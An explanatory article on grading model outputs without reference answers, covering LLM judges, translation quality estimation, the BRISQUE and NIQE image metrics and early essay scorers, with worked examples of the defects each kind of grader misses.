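# Grading model outputs without a reference answer, and the failure types such graders miss

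## What a grader without a reference answer does

A reference-free grader is a program that scores an output, such as a photograph, a telephone recording, a translation or a chatbot's reply, without a correct version to compare it with. Image and speech researchers also call it a no-reference, blind or non-intrusive metric, and translation researchers call the task quality estimation. The first such graders computed a score from a few measurements that a designer had picked, so they could miss a defect the designer had not thought of. Later ones learn what to measure from data, and many teams now prompt a large language model to assess another model's output. It is harder to say whether learned graders also miss defects their designers had not thought of, because nobody has listed what they measure.

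*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a small case in which a grader passed a bad answer. A user asked a chatbot that answers from retrieved passages how much it costs, on average, to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. But one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500, and human annotators had marked the reply as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues gave the reply alone to an LLM judge (a language model instructed to look for errors) in three separate runs, and it found none. When they attached the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and pointed to the price range. The reply is fluent and careful, and a good assistant should admit ignorance when its passages don't contain the answer.

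### Reference answers and source material

Image researchers sort graders by how much of the reference, the undamaged original image, they receive. *Q-Agent* (2025), a paper on repairing damaged photographs, gives the usual definitions. A full-reference grader compares the test image with the complete original, e.g. a compressed copy with the photograph it came from. A reduced-reference grader receives only partial information about the original, which helps when a video link lacks the bandwidth to carry the original as well. A no-reference grader receives only the test image.

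A grader of text may receive other material besides the output and a correct version of it. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) uses "reference" for a text that can count as correct, usually because a person wrote or checked it, and "context" for everything else the grader receives apart from the output. The context is the text to translate in translation, the document in summarisation, and the conversation so far in dialogue. Most context is source material, which the output was made from or had to respect. A grader that reads a German sentence next to its English translation is therefore still reference-free, because the German sentence is not a translation that the English could match. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), Google's grader MetricX-25 has one version that takes the source, one that takes a reference, and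 a hybrid that can take either or both. The team made the hybrid its main entry in a 2025 competition partly because some of the language pairs had no references.

Checking a translation against its source can reveal different errors than checking it against a reference translation. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, use the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which doesn't specify whose proposal it was. A human translator may write the reference so that the proposal is Mohan's. A grader that compares other translations with that reference will mark down one that keeps the ambiguity, even though it is more faithful to the source.

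Kumar and colleagues tested how well a source text and a reference answer can substitute for each other. On news summaries, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences a judge flags and the share of sound sentences it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. Their judge scored 0.565 with the summary alone and 0.769 with the news article attached. With a human-written reference summary instead of the article, it scored 0.552, no better than with the summary alone. They think the judge mistook faithful sentences for unsupported ones when the reference left out their content. On questions with a single correct answer, the reference helped more than the source did. The judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the supporting knowledge and 0.645 with neither. These results come from one judge model and one corpus for each task, but it is plausible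 that a reference helps most when it gives the only acceptable answer.

Image graders can also have source material to check against, though they seldom use it. When a program restores a damaged photograph, the result has to be faithful to the damaged version. *CDI* (2025) argues that the common no-reference graders measure how good a picture looks, not its fidelity, and proposes a grader that uses the damaged version. A program can turn a blurred face into a sharp face with different features, and a grader that receives only the sharp face can't detect the change.

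### Why do without a reference

The most obvious reason to grade without a reference answer is that references are expensive. People have to write and check them, and many tasks need several per item because, as Ito and colleagues point out, the same information can be expressed in many equally good ways. For open-ended work such as dialogue or stories, it is hard to collect enough of them. In photography, an undamaged original often does not exist, and even when one does, it may be the wrong standard. *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (2025) observes that full-reference graders usually assume the original is perfect, and tend to fail when an enhancement program has produced something better than the original.

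Most reference-free grading methods need human ratings or other training data. References are also still useful. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports on an annual competition for translation graders. Large language models did well at comparing whole translation systems, but older reference-based graders beat them at scoring individual segments (sentences or short passages). Ito and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite when few references were available, so the comparison depends a good deal on the references.

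### From output to decision

Most reference-free graders follow the same sequence of steps, whatever they grade. The grader receives an input, which is the output under test, perhaps with source material. It computes features from that input. If the features are f₁ to fₖ, the simplest grader combines them as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b

and its designers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come as close as possible to ratings that people gave to a training set. BRISQUE, a widely used image grader, fits statistics of pixel brightness to ratings in roughly this spirit. COMET-QE, a learned grader for translation, takes its features from a language model that had already trained on many languages, and fits those to human scores.

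Some graders are trained without human ratings. Ito and colleagues describe designers who damage good texts, for instance by dropping words, and train the grader to score the damaged copies as bad. This costs little, but somebody again has to draw up a list, this time of kinds of damage. An LLM judge usually needs no task-specific training and instead works from a rubric in its prompt.

A translation agency may use the scores to send low-scoring segments to a human reviser. A developer may drop low-scoring texts from a training set, pick the best of several candidate outputs, or use the score as a reward in training another model. The first two uses need a threshold. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) shows how to measure a threshold's effects. If the agency flags every segment that scores below the threshold, recall is the share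 of faulty segments it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound segments it flags. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also sends more sound segments to the reviser.

Plotting a grader's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for guessing. Garland and Berger measured this area for the grader MetricX-23-QE on Chinese-to-English translations from a 2023 competition. It was 0.813 on the output of a bottom-ranked translation system and 0.721 on the output of a top-ranked one. Two other graders in the same test also did worse on the top-ranked system's output. Better translations seem to be harder to grade, presumably because their remaining mistakes are less obvious.

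### Ratings, correlation and recall

In image and speech research, the human rating is usually a mean opinion score, which is the average of a panel's ratings of one item on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). If five listeners rate a recording 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4, its mean opinion score is 4.0. A recording rated 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 also gets 4.0, though one listener evidently heard a flaw that the others missed or forgave. A grader trained on the averages gets the same target score for both recordings and no information about the disagreement.

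People use the term for both the predictions of programs and the opinions of panels. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards in this field, prescribes separate terms for the two in Recommendation P.800.1 (ITU, 2016), which also distinguishes listening quality from conversational quality. The companion Recommendation P.800.2 (ITU, 2016) describes the minimum information that anyone publishing such a score should supply with it.

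Translation competitions often collect marked errors instead of opinions. In the 2023 data that Garland and Berger used, the penalty was normally 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for a minor slip of fluency or punctuation. The organisers added up the penalties for each segment, so five minor errors can give the same total as one major mistranslation, and readers can't tell from the total which of the two a segment contains.

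To test a grader, researchers commonly compare its ordering of a set of items with the ordering by human ratings. Take five recordings:

| Recording | Mean opinion score | Listeners' rank | Grader's score | Grader's rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 1 | 82 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4.1 | 2 | 88 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3.5 | 3 | 61 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2.8 | 4 | 47 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
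| E | 1.9 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n items without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here Σd² is 2 and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical orderings give 1, and unrelated ones give values around 0.

A grader's scores can correlate highly with human ratings even if the grader misses every case of a rare failure type. Suppose a team has 1,000 translations of medical leaflets, and ten of them contain a wrong number, such as a dose of 50 milligrams where the original has 5. Human raters rank those ten at the bottom. The grader orders the other 990 exactly as the raters do, but it gives the ten the best scores because they read smoothly. Each of the ten is then 990 places too high, and each of the others is ten places too low. The squared rank differences sum to 10 × 990² + 990 × 10² = 9,900,000, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.94. If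 the team sends the 100 lowest-scoring translations to a reviser, recall on wrong numbers is zero. The team would have to send more than 990 translations for the reviser to see even one of the ten.

Even this arrangement, the worst possible, barely lowers the correlation ρ. When a share p of the items has the defect, ρ falls by about 6p(1 − p). If one output in a thousand has the defect, ρ stays above 0.99.

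Reporting recall instead of correlation helps only if recall is calculated separately for each failure type. Garland and Berger count a segment as faulty if it contains at least one error of any kind. In one of their test sets, 799 of 1,177 segments were faulty. If eight of those were faulty only because of wrong numbers, a grader that missed all eight would lose one percentage point of recall.

### Three ways to miss a failure

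One way to find where a grader misses a failure is to imagine a defective output and a matching one without the defect, then identify the step at which the grader stops treating them differently.

Sometimes the two are identical from the start. The twin of the second-floor answer is the same reply in a case where the passages really do not mention cost. A judge that receives only the reply gets the same input both times, so any verdict it gives will be wrong for one of them. This failure is due to missing evidence. A more capable judge may guess better by using background information about building costs, but nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

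*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a reply with the same property. The airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The decision does not mention a grader, but a grader given only the chatbot's reply would have found clear instructions and a deadline.

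Other cases involve unused evidence, which reaches the grader but has little or no effect on the score. For example, an image grader whose features measure blur and noise receives every pixel of a hand with six fingers, but none of its features counts fingers. Learned graders can behave similarly. Ito and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for cleaning training data in which COMET-QE was good at detecting wrong word order but poor at detecting numbers that differed between source and translation, although it received both texts.

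Gain and colleagues measured how much COMET, a related grader that receives the source, the translation and a reference, relies on the source. COMET is not reference-free, but it shows how little a trained grader can rely on one of its inputs. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced the source with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the average score fell only from 0.890 to 0.846. When they replaced the reference instead, it fell to 0.428. Across all the language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score on average more than ten times as much as replacing the source. This may well be because a translation that agrees with a human reference probably is good, and source and reference never conflict in ordinary data, so training gives COMET little reason to check one against the other. A team can therefore give a grader the source and gain very little from it.

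The remaining possibility is unrecorded detection, where the grader's output reflects the defect but the verdict or decision doesn't change. For example, an LLM judge with a rubric for helpfulness and tone may output a comment that a quotation appears nowhere in the source, yet give full marks for both. Or a faulty translation's score may drop from 0.91 to 0.84 when the agency's threshold is 0.70, so the client still receives it. Part of the trouble is that a single score holds little information. Kumar and colleagues note that a mark from 1 to 5 carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, per response, so it can't also show what kind of defect lowered it. A new rubric line or a stricter threshold might catch either of these failures, but neither would have given the judge the price range it needed for the second-floor answer.

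## How hand-chosen image statistics become a quality score

Early no-reference image graders usually measured one kind of damage. JPEG compression, for instance, divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each one separately, so heavy compression leaves faint edges every 8 pixels. As the Laboratory for Image & Video Engineering's *No Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment* explains, a program can estimate how strong those edges are without the original. But such a program is little use on a blurred picture, and its user has to know beforehand that compression is the likely problem.

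BRISQUE, the image grader mentioned above, was an attempt to avoid this. In *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012) proposed features that measure how far a picture departs from the usual statistics of photographs, whatever the cause. The method consists of a handful of formulas, so we can work out on paper some of the defects it must miss.

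### Normalising the pixels

BRISQUE uses the brightness of each pixel, typically a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and ignores colour. Around each pixel it takes a window of 7 by 7 pixels and computes the local mean μ and the local standard deviation σ, giving more weight to pixels near the centre of the window. The weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. It then replaces the pixel's brightness I with

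n = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

The 1 in the denominator keeps the result stable in flat areas such as a clear sky, where σ is close to 0.

In undamaged photographs, a histogram of these normalised values is close to a normal distribution, almost regardless of the subject. Mittal and colleagues take this observation from the vision scientist Daniel Ruderman. Researchers call such regularities natural scene statistics. "Natural" here covers any unprocessed photograph, including one of a car park.

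Part of the explanation is that photographs consist mostly of surfaces whose brightness changes gradually, with occasional sharp edges between them. Raw brightness varies widely between photographs because it depends on the lighting and the subject. Subtracting the local mean removes most of that difference. The remainders are small on a plain wall and large in a hedge, so a histogram that mixes the two has a tall peak and long tails. Dividing by σ puts the wall and the hedge on roughly the same scale. This makes it plausible that normalised photographs resemble each other, but it doesn't prove that the histogram must be normal, which Mittal and colleagues observed rather than proved.

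Different kinds of damage change the histogram in different ways. Blur removes fine texture, so more of the values lie near zero, and the relatively few large ones that remain are at the edges of objects. White noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel, thins the tails.

### From histograms to 36 features

BRISQUE summarises the histogram by fitting a generalised Gaussian distribution to it. The density is

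f(x) = α / (2βΓ(1/α)) · exp(−(|x|/β)^α), with β = s·√(Γ(1/α)/Γ(3/α))

where s² is the variance and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The shape parameter α is the interesting one. At α = 2 the curve is the normal distribution, and at α = 1 it is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. To estimate α, the program can divide the square of the average absolute value by the average of the squared values. This ratio is about 0.64 for a normal distribution and 0.5 for a Laplace distribution, and every other α has its own ratio.

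*Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features* (Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2016) gives fitted values for a photograph and two damaged copies. The shape was 2.09 for the undamaged photograph, 1.12 for the copy compressed with JPEG2000 (a successor to JPEG), and 3.02 for the copy with added white noise. The shape and the variance are the first two features.

Another sixteen features describe neighbouring pixels. BRISQUE multiplies each pixel's normalised value separately by those of four neighbours: the pixel to its right, the one below and the two diagonally below. A product is positive if both pixels are brighter than their surroundings or both are darker. In an undamaged photograph, the signs of neighbours follow a regular pattern, and independent noise disrupts it. The histogram of these products can be lopsided, so BRISQUE fits an asymmetric version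 of the curve with a separate spread on each side of zero. It keeps four numbers for each direction: the shape, the left variance, the right variance and a mean that is zero when the two sides have equal spread.

That makes 18 features. BRISQUE then smooths the picture, shrinks it to half its width and height, and computes the same 18 features again, because some damage is easier to detect at a coarser scale. Mittal and colleagues found that adding more scales helped little. The result is 36 numbers, and nothing else about the picture can affect the score.

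The last step turns these numbers into a score. Instead of a weighted sum, Mittal and colleagues used support vector regression, which can follow curved relationships. With the version they chose, the score of a picture with features x is

score = Σ cᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where xᵢ stands for the features of training picture i, and γ determines how quickly a training picture's influence fades with distance. The fitting procedure picks the coefficients cᵢ and the constant b so that the scores come close to the human ratings, and it disregards errors below a set margin.

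Each exponential in the formula is close to 1 if the new picture's 36 features are near those of the training picture, and close to 0 if they are far away. The score therefore depends mostly on how people rated training pictures with similar statistics. If a new kind of damage moves the features far from those of every training picture, the regression has no ratings of similar pictures to use, and the score approaches b whether the damage is slight or severe.

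### The tests on LIVE and TID2008

Mittal and colleagues tested BRISQUE on the LIVE database, which contains 779 damaged versions of 29 photographs. The damage is of five types: JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, white noise, blur, and simulated transmission errors on a fading wireless channel. The database's human ratings are difference scores, which compare each damaged picture with its original, so a higher number means worse quality.

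In each of 1,000 trials, BRISQUE was trained on a random 80 percent of the data and tested on the other 20 percent, with no scene in both parts. Its median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.94. SSIM, a popular full-reference grader that compares local structure in the original and distorted pictures, reached 0.91, and MS-SSIM, which does this at several resolutions, reached 0.95. Beating SSIM without seeing the original is impressive, but BRISQUE had an advantage because SSIM has no training step. BRISQUE had learned from ratings in the same database, and its training data included all five distortion types used in the test.

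The neighbour products alone gave a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the single-pixel features, which were the shape and variance of the normalised pixels. Mittal and colleagues also used the 36 features to classify which of the five distortions a picture had, with 88.6 percent accuracy. The classifier always identified white noise correctly, but it sometimes confused JPEG2000 compression with transmission errors, which is understandable because the pictures with transmission errors had first been compressed with JPEG2000. The features therefore often contain information about the type of damage that a single quality score leaves out.

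A second test trained BRISQUE on all of LIVE and applied it to TID2008, another group's database of 1,700 damaged pictures with 17 distortion types. The test used only the four types that also occur in LIVE, which are two kinds of compression, white noise and blur. It also left out the one artificial scene, because BRISQUE depends on the statistics of photographs. If the pictures are spread evenly over scenes and types, the test covered 384 of the 1,700. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.896, slightly below SSIM's 0.902.

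This is reasonable evidence that BRISQUE had not just memorised the scenes or rating habits of LIVE. On white noise, though, its correlation fell from 0.98 on LIVE to 0.83 on TID2008, where even the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a crude pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original, reached 0.92. The test also doesn't show how well BRISQUE handles the 13 distortion types that the team left out. A held-out test would have measured that, and researchers have since run such tests on the successor database, TID2013.

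Mittal and colleagues write in their introduction that their approach "is not limited by the type of distortions that afflict the image," but in discussing the results they say that BRISQUE can replace graders such as SSIM "to the extent distortions can be trained on." The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first is about the features and the second about the regression. None of the 36 features is specific to blur or compression, so in principle any damage that disturbs the statistics can change them, though the first statement is too strong even for the features alone. The regression learns how bad each change looks to people from rated examples, which covered five types of distortion.

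### Defects that leave the features unchanged

A pixel with a brightness of 120, in a neighbourhood with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 19, has a normalised value of (120 − 100)/(19 + 1) = 1. The table shows what happens to this value when the brightness or contrast of the whole picture changes.

| Change to every pixel | Pixel | Local mean | Local deviation | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
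| None | 120 | 100 | 19 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Add 30 | 150 | 130 | 19 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 180 | 150 | 28.5 | 30/29.5 = 1.02 |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 12 | 10 | 1.9 | 2/2.9 = 0.69 |

Adding 30 to every pixel raises each pixel and its local mean equally, so the difference between them doesn't change, and neither does the local deviation. The normalised values therefore stay the same, as do the neighbour products, which BRISQUE computes from them. Smoothing and shrinking the brighter picture gives a half-size copy that is also 30 units brighter, so the features from that copy don't change either. All 36 features and the score stay the same.

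Contrast does not cancel completely, because of the 1 in the denominator. In this example, stretching the contrast can't raise the normalised value above 20/19, or about 1.05. The effect is larger where σ is small. In a patch of sky with σ = 0.5, multiplying the contrast by 1.5 raises the normalised value of a pixel 0.5 above the mean from 0.33 to 0.43. A drastic loss of contrast, as in the last row of the table, also has a clear effect. So BRISQUE barely registers a moderate contrast change in textured areas, but may register a severe one.

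Adding 30 does alter the histogram if it takes pixels past 255, the top of the scale. The file stores 255 for every pixel that was above 225, so an area of bright cloud can become completely flat, with normalised values of 0 throughout. BRISQUE may therefore penalise an overexposed photograph for its lost detail, but not for being too bright.

These defects are plausible. The 13 distortion types that Mittal and colleagues left out of their TID2008 test included a shift in average brightness and a change in contrast. More training data would not have helped with the brightness shift. If the original and the brightened copy have the same 36 features, the regression must give them the same score, even after training on thousands of brightened pictures with human ratings. A distortion that changes the features but was missing from the training data is easier to handle, because a designer can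 add rated examples and refit the regression.

We can derive other blind spots in the same way. BRISQUE uses only brightness, so a colour cast that turns faces green without changing any pixel's brightness doesn't affect the score. The histograms also discard position. Turning a photograph upside down barely changes the features, because each pixel still has the same neighbours along the same four lines. BRISQUE would therefore probably miss the six-fingered hand mentioned earlier if the extra finger has ordinary skin texture.

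The score also misses small defects, because they affect too few of the normalised values to change the fitted curves much. In a picture of 512 by 768 pixels, a garbled square of 40 by 40 affects about half a percent of the values, counting those whose windows overlap it. If the square covers somebody's face, though, it might be the only thing a viewer notices.

### NIQE and the attempt to do without examples

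The team developed its next grader, the Natural Image Quality Evaluator (NIQE, published in 2013), using only undamaged photographs, without human ratings. The team's lab, the Laboratory for Image & Video Engineering, presents NIQE as a response to the leading general-purpose graders, which needed "knowledge about anticipated distortions" in the form of damaged examples and human ratings of them.

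NIQE builds on the same normalised pixels as BRISQUE. It computes features for many patches of the undamaged photographs and summarises them by a vector of averages m₁ and a covariance matrix Σ₁, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new picture it computes m₂ and Σ₂ from that picture's own patches. The score is the distance between the two summaries:

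D = √[ (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ · ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ · (m₁ − m₂) ]

With a single feature, D is the absolute difference between two averages divided by a pooled standard deviation. Suppose the shape parameter averages 2.1 in the undamaged photographs, with a variance of 0.04, and 1.5 in the new picture, with a variance of 0.05. Then D = 0.6/√0.045, or about 2.8. D would be the same if the new picture averaged 2.7, because that is also 0.6 away from 2.1.

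In this example, people may find a shift towards 1.5 much more annoying than a shift towards 2.7, but NIQE can't account for that because D is calculated without human ratings. D measures only how unusual a picture's statistics are, and NIQE treats more unusual statistics as a sign of worse quality.

This works well on LIVE. Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015), in *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*, list a rank correlation of 0.91 for NIQE and 0.94 for BRISQUE, so NIQE loses little accuracy by dispensing with all the ratings. Because NIQE was also trained without distorted images, the result is some evidence that a grader can detect distortions absent from its training data, at least if they disturb the statistics it measures. The evidence would be stronger if the features had been chosen without knowledge of those distortions. Mittal and colleagues had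 already studied in the BRISQUE paper how each of LIVE's five distortions changes the features, and had plotted each feature's correlation with the human ratings.

NIQE also misses changes that normalisation removes. For example, a uniform brightness shift doesn't change m₂ or Σ₂, so D stays the same.

### Photographs with real, mixed damage

The distortions in LIVE are artificial. Its makers started with excellent photographs and usually applied one kind of damage at a chosen strength. A phone photo taken in a dim restaurant may be underexposed, noisy and blurred by an unsteady hand, and the phone then compresses it. These flaws can affect one another. Compression, for example, treats noise as fine detail and turns it into blotches that resemble neither ordinary noise nor ordinary compression damage.

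To test graders on such pictures, Ghadiyaram and Bovik collected 1,162 photographs from many different phones and tablets and added no damage of their own. More than 8,100 people gave over 350,000 ratings online. When Ghadiyaram and Bovik randomly split each picture's raters into halves, the two sets of mean opinion scores had a linear correlation of 0.99, so noisy ratings are an unlikely explanation for a grader's poor results.

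They extracted the features of several graders from these photographs and refitted each grader's regression, using 80 percent of the pictures for training and 20 percent for testing. NIQE has no regression to fit. The table gives median rank correlations from the 2015 paper, and its second column leaves out 149 night photographs.

| Grader | LIVE (artificial damage) | Phone photographs (real damage) |
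|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| C-DIIVINE | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| FRIQUEE | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| DIIVINE | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| BLIINDS-II | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| NIQE | 0.91 | 0.42 |

DIIVINE, C-DIIVINE and BLIINDS-II also rely on natural scene statistics but compute them after mathematically transforming the picture. FRIQUEE is Ghadiyaram and Bovik's own grader. The six graders range from 0.40 to 0.68 on the phone photographs, although they lie within 0.03 of each other on LIVE, where the results could easily have made the problem look nearly solved. BRISQUE still reached 0.60 when Ghadiyaram and Bovik put the night photographs back in, so those were not the main difficulty.

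If BRISQUE's only problem had been a lack of rated examples of real damage, retraining it on several hundred should have gone a long way towards fixing it. The 2016 paper suggests that the shape parameter can also miss real damage. Ghadiyaram and Bovik fitted it to a phone photograph with obvious blur and low-light noise and got 2.12, almost the same as the 2.09 of the undamaged photograph. The two kinds of damage may partly cancel, since blur tends to lower the shape parameter and noise can raise it. In LIVE, most of the pictures that people rated highly had values near 2 and the bad ones had other values, but some of the worst phone photographs also had values near 2.

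The shape is only one of BRISQUE's 36 features, and Ghadiyaram and Bovik acknowledge that a grader combining many features might separate pictures that overlap in one or two. But the retrained BRISQUE used all 36 and reached only about 0.6. Some of the decline probably has other causes. Real photographs differ in subject and composition as well as damage, and people's ratings may reflect that. Ranking five strengths of the same blur is also easier than deciding whether a dark picture is worse than a shaky one.

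FRIQUEE uses more features, 564 in total. Many come from colour, and some come from the map of local deviations σ, which BRISQUE computes but uses only as a divisor. Ghadiyaram and Bovik say earlier designers had "largely ignored" this map. One of FRIQUEE's features is the map's average. In the worked example above, multiplying every pixel by 1.5 raises σ from 19 to 28.5, so this average would change with a contrast change that BRISQUE nearly misses. It would not change with the brightness shift, which leaves σ at 19. Other new features, including some from a map of yellow light, clearly separated the blurred and noisy phone photograph from the undamaged one.

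With the same kind of regression for both, the 2016 paper reports 0.66 for FRIQUEE and 0.58 for BRISQUE on the phone photographs, so the additional features seem to help. But FRIQUEE uses more than fifteen times as many features as BRISQUE and closes only a fraction of the gap to the LIVE results. The designers also added these features after seeing where the old ones failed, so they are not guaranteed to work on kinds of damage the designers had not yet seen.

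Real photographs also make it harder to define a failure type. Ghadiyaram and Bovik stress that the mixed distortions in their collection can't be sorted into types, and they report correlations for the collection as a whole. One can't calculate recall on blur from these results, or tell which combinations of distortions the graders missed most often.

### Games and animated films

BRISQUE and NIQE assume that a good picture has the statistics of a photograph. Even a flawless cartoon frame may not. In *Perceptual quality evaluation of synthetic pictures distorted by compression and transmission*, Kundu, Choi and colleagues (2018) tested how this affects the scores. They took 25 images from video games and animated films, such as *The Lion King*, and made 500 damaged versions with five distortions: blur, noise, JPEG compression, transmission errors, and jagged edges from crude enlargement.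 Sixty-four people rated them, and the team kept the ratings of 52.

After retraining on these images, BRISQUE had a median rank correlation of 0.789 with the ratings. NIQE, which still used its model of undamaged photographs, had 0.377. NIQE did better on each distortion separately, with 0.740 for noise, 0.732 for JPEG compression and about 0.43 for both blur and jagged edges. Apparently NIQE could often rank images correctly by how noisy they were, but did badly at ranking images with different subjects and different kinds of damage on one scale.

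Kundu and colleagues offer a reason. In a separate comparison of 221 synthetic images with 500 photographs, the shape parameter clustered around 2 for the photographs, but it varied more for the synthetic images and was usually below 2. Cartoons have large areas of uniform colour with abrupt boundaries, so most of their normalised values are close to 0 and the histogram has a sharp peak. In a photograph, such a peak would suggest blur or compression, so NIQE can give an undistorted cartoon frame a bad score.

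Retraining let BRISQUE adapt because the ratings reflected that people don't mind flat colours in a cartoon. The synthetic images had nearly the same kinds of damage as LIVE, so this result concerns unfamiliar content more than unfamiliar damage. In practice, though, the two problems can occur together. A game company that applied NIQE with a threshold chosen on photographs would probably reject some clean frames, and if it relaxed the threshold to accept them, it would also accept some blurred ones.

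## Hand-chosen features for essays and telephone speech

Computers graded school essays decades before BRISQUE graded photographs. Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He faced much the same problem as the image researchers, because a program could not measure the qualities that readers care about. Page coined two terms in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A trin (from "intrinsic") is a quality that matters to a human reader, such as apt word choice. A prox (from "approximation") is something a computer can measure that tends to accompany a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. In these terms, BRISQUE's 36 features are proxes for how good a picture looks.

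For the first trial, at least four teachers independently rated each of 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program computed 30 proxes, and a regression chose the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings. Here are seven of the thirty:

| Prox | Correlation with teachers' ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
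| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number of spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Title present | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The weights don't follow the correlations because the proxes overlap. Essays with longer words probably also vary more in word length, so average word length adds little once the sum includes that variation. Essay length has the largest weight of the thirty proxes.

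The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. As a stricter check, Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students, which four teachers also graded. He compared the five sets of grades in pairs, in a table headed "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, so the computer agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other.

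Critics told Page that a computer might grade mechanics but never originality. In 1966 he had eight teachers rate each of 256 essays on five traits, then tried to predict each trait from the same 30 proxes. After corrections for chance and for disagreement among the teachers, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. Page concluded that creativity had looked hard for the computer to grade only because teachers rated it inconsistently.

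But none of the 30 proxes measures an idea. A more likely explanation is that students with original ideas also tended to use longer and more varied words. If so, a correlation can't show which of the two the program measured. Page also acknowledged that his programs "largely ignored order and sequence". Shuffling the sentences of an essay would ruin its argument without changing the number of words, commas or spelling errors.

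Page was still using this approach when Education Week (1995) reported on a trial of his software with 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing examination. The trial used 1,014 of the essays to tune the program. Page continued to think that "the proxes do a good job".

### The features of e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has used its essay grader, e-rater, since 1999. The first version had more than 60 features, and a statistical procedure picked the most predictive ones for each essay topic. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett criticise this method because the resulting weights may be the best for predicting the scores of a particular group of readers but are not grounded in a theory of good writing.

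The second version was partly an answer to such complaints. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, reduced the list to ten features that a teacher could recognise:

| Features | What e-rater computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | Four rates of errors or stylistic faults per word |
| Organisation | How many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay are present |
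| Development | The average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary, word length | How rare the words are, and how many letters they have |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's essays use the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those of the best essays |

E-rater standardises each feature by subtracting its average over a set of essays and dividing by its standard deviation, then takes a weighted sum of the results. The weights can come from a regression on human scores or from expert judgement. Attali and Burstein found that a single fixed set of weights did about as well as weights fitted to each topic. Finally, e-rater rescales the scores to have the same average and spread as one human rater's scores.

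Organisation and development generally received the highest weights. The two topic vocabulary features, the only ones that depend on what the essay is about, together accounted for 15 percent of the weight on average.

Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features fairly independent of essay length, but the error rates still depend on it. E-rater adds 1 to the number of errors, divides by the number of words, and then takes the logarithm. Before the logarithm, an error-free essay of 200 words has a rate of 1/200, or 0.005, and an error-free essay of 400 words has a rate of 0.0025, so the longer essay gets the better value on grammar.

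The list of features also shows what this version of e-rater must miss. Suppose one history essay contains the sentence "Wellington defeated Napoleon at Waterloo" and a second, otherwise identical essay has "Napoleon defeated Wellington at Waterloo." Both sentences are grammatical and use the same words, so the essays have the same word lengths, the same vocabulary, and the same parts with the same lengths. E-rater therefore has no basis for scoring the false one lower. This is a case of unused evidence, as defined earlier, because the program receives the whole sentence.

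### Agreement with human raters

Burstein and Chodorow report in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* that e-rater agreed with human readers about 92 percent of the time on average, as often as two human readers agreed with each other. Percentages this high are easier to reach if scores one point apart count as agreement, a common convention on a six-point scale.

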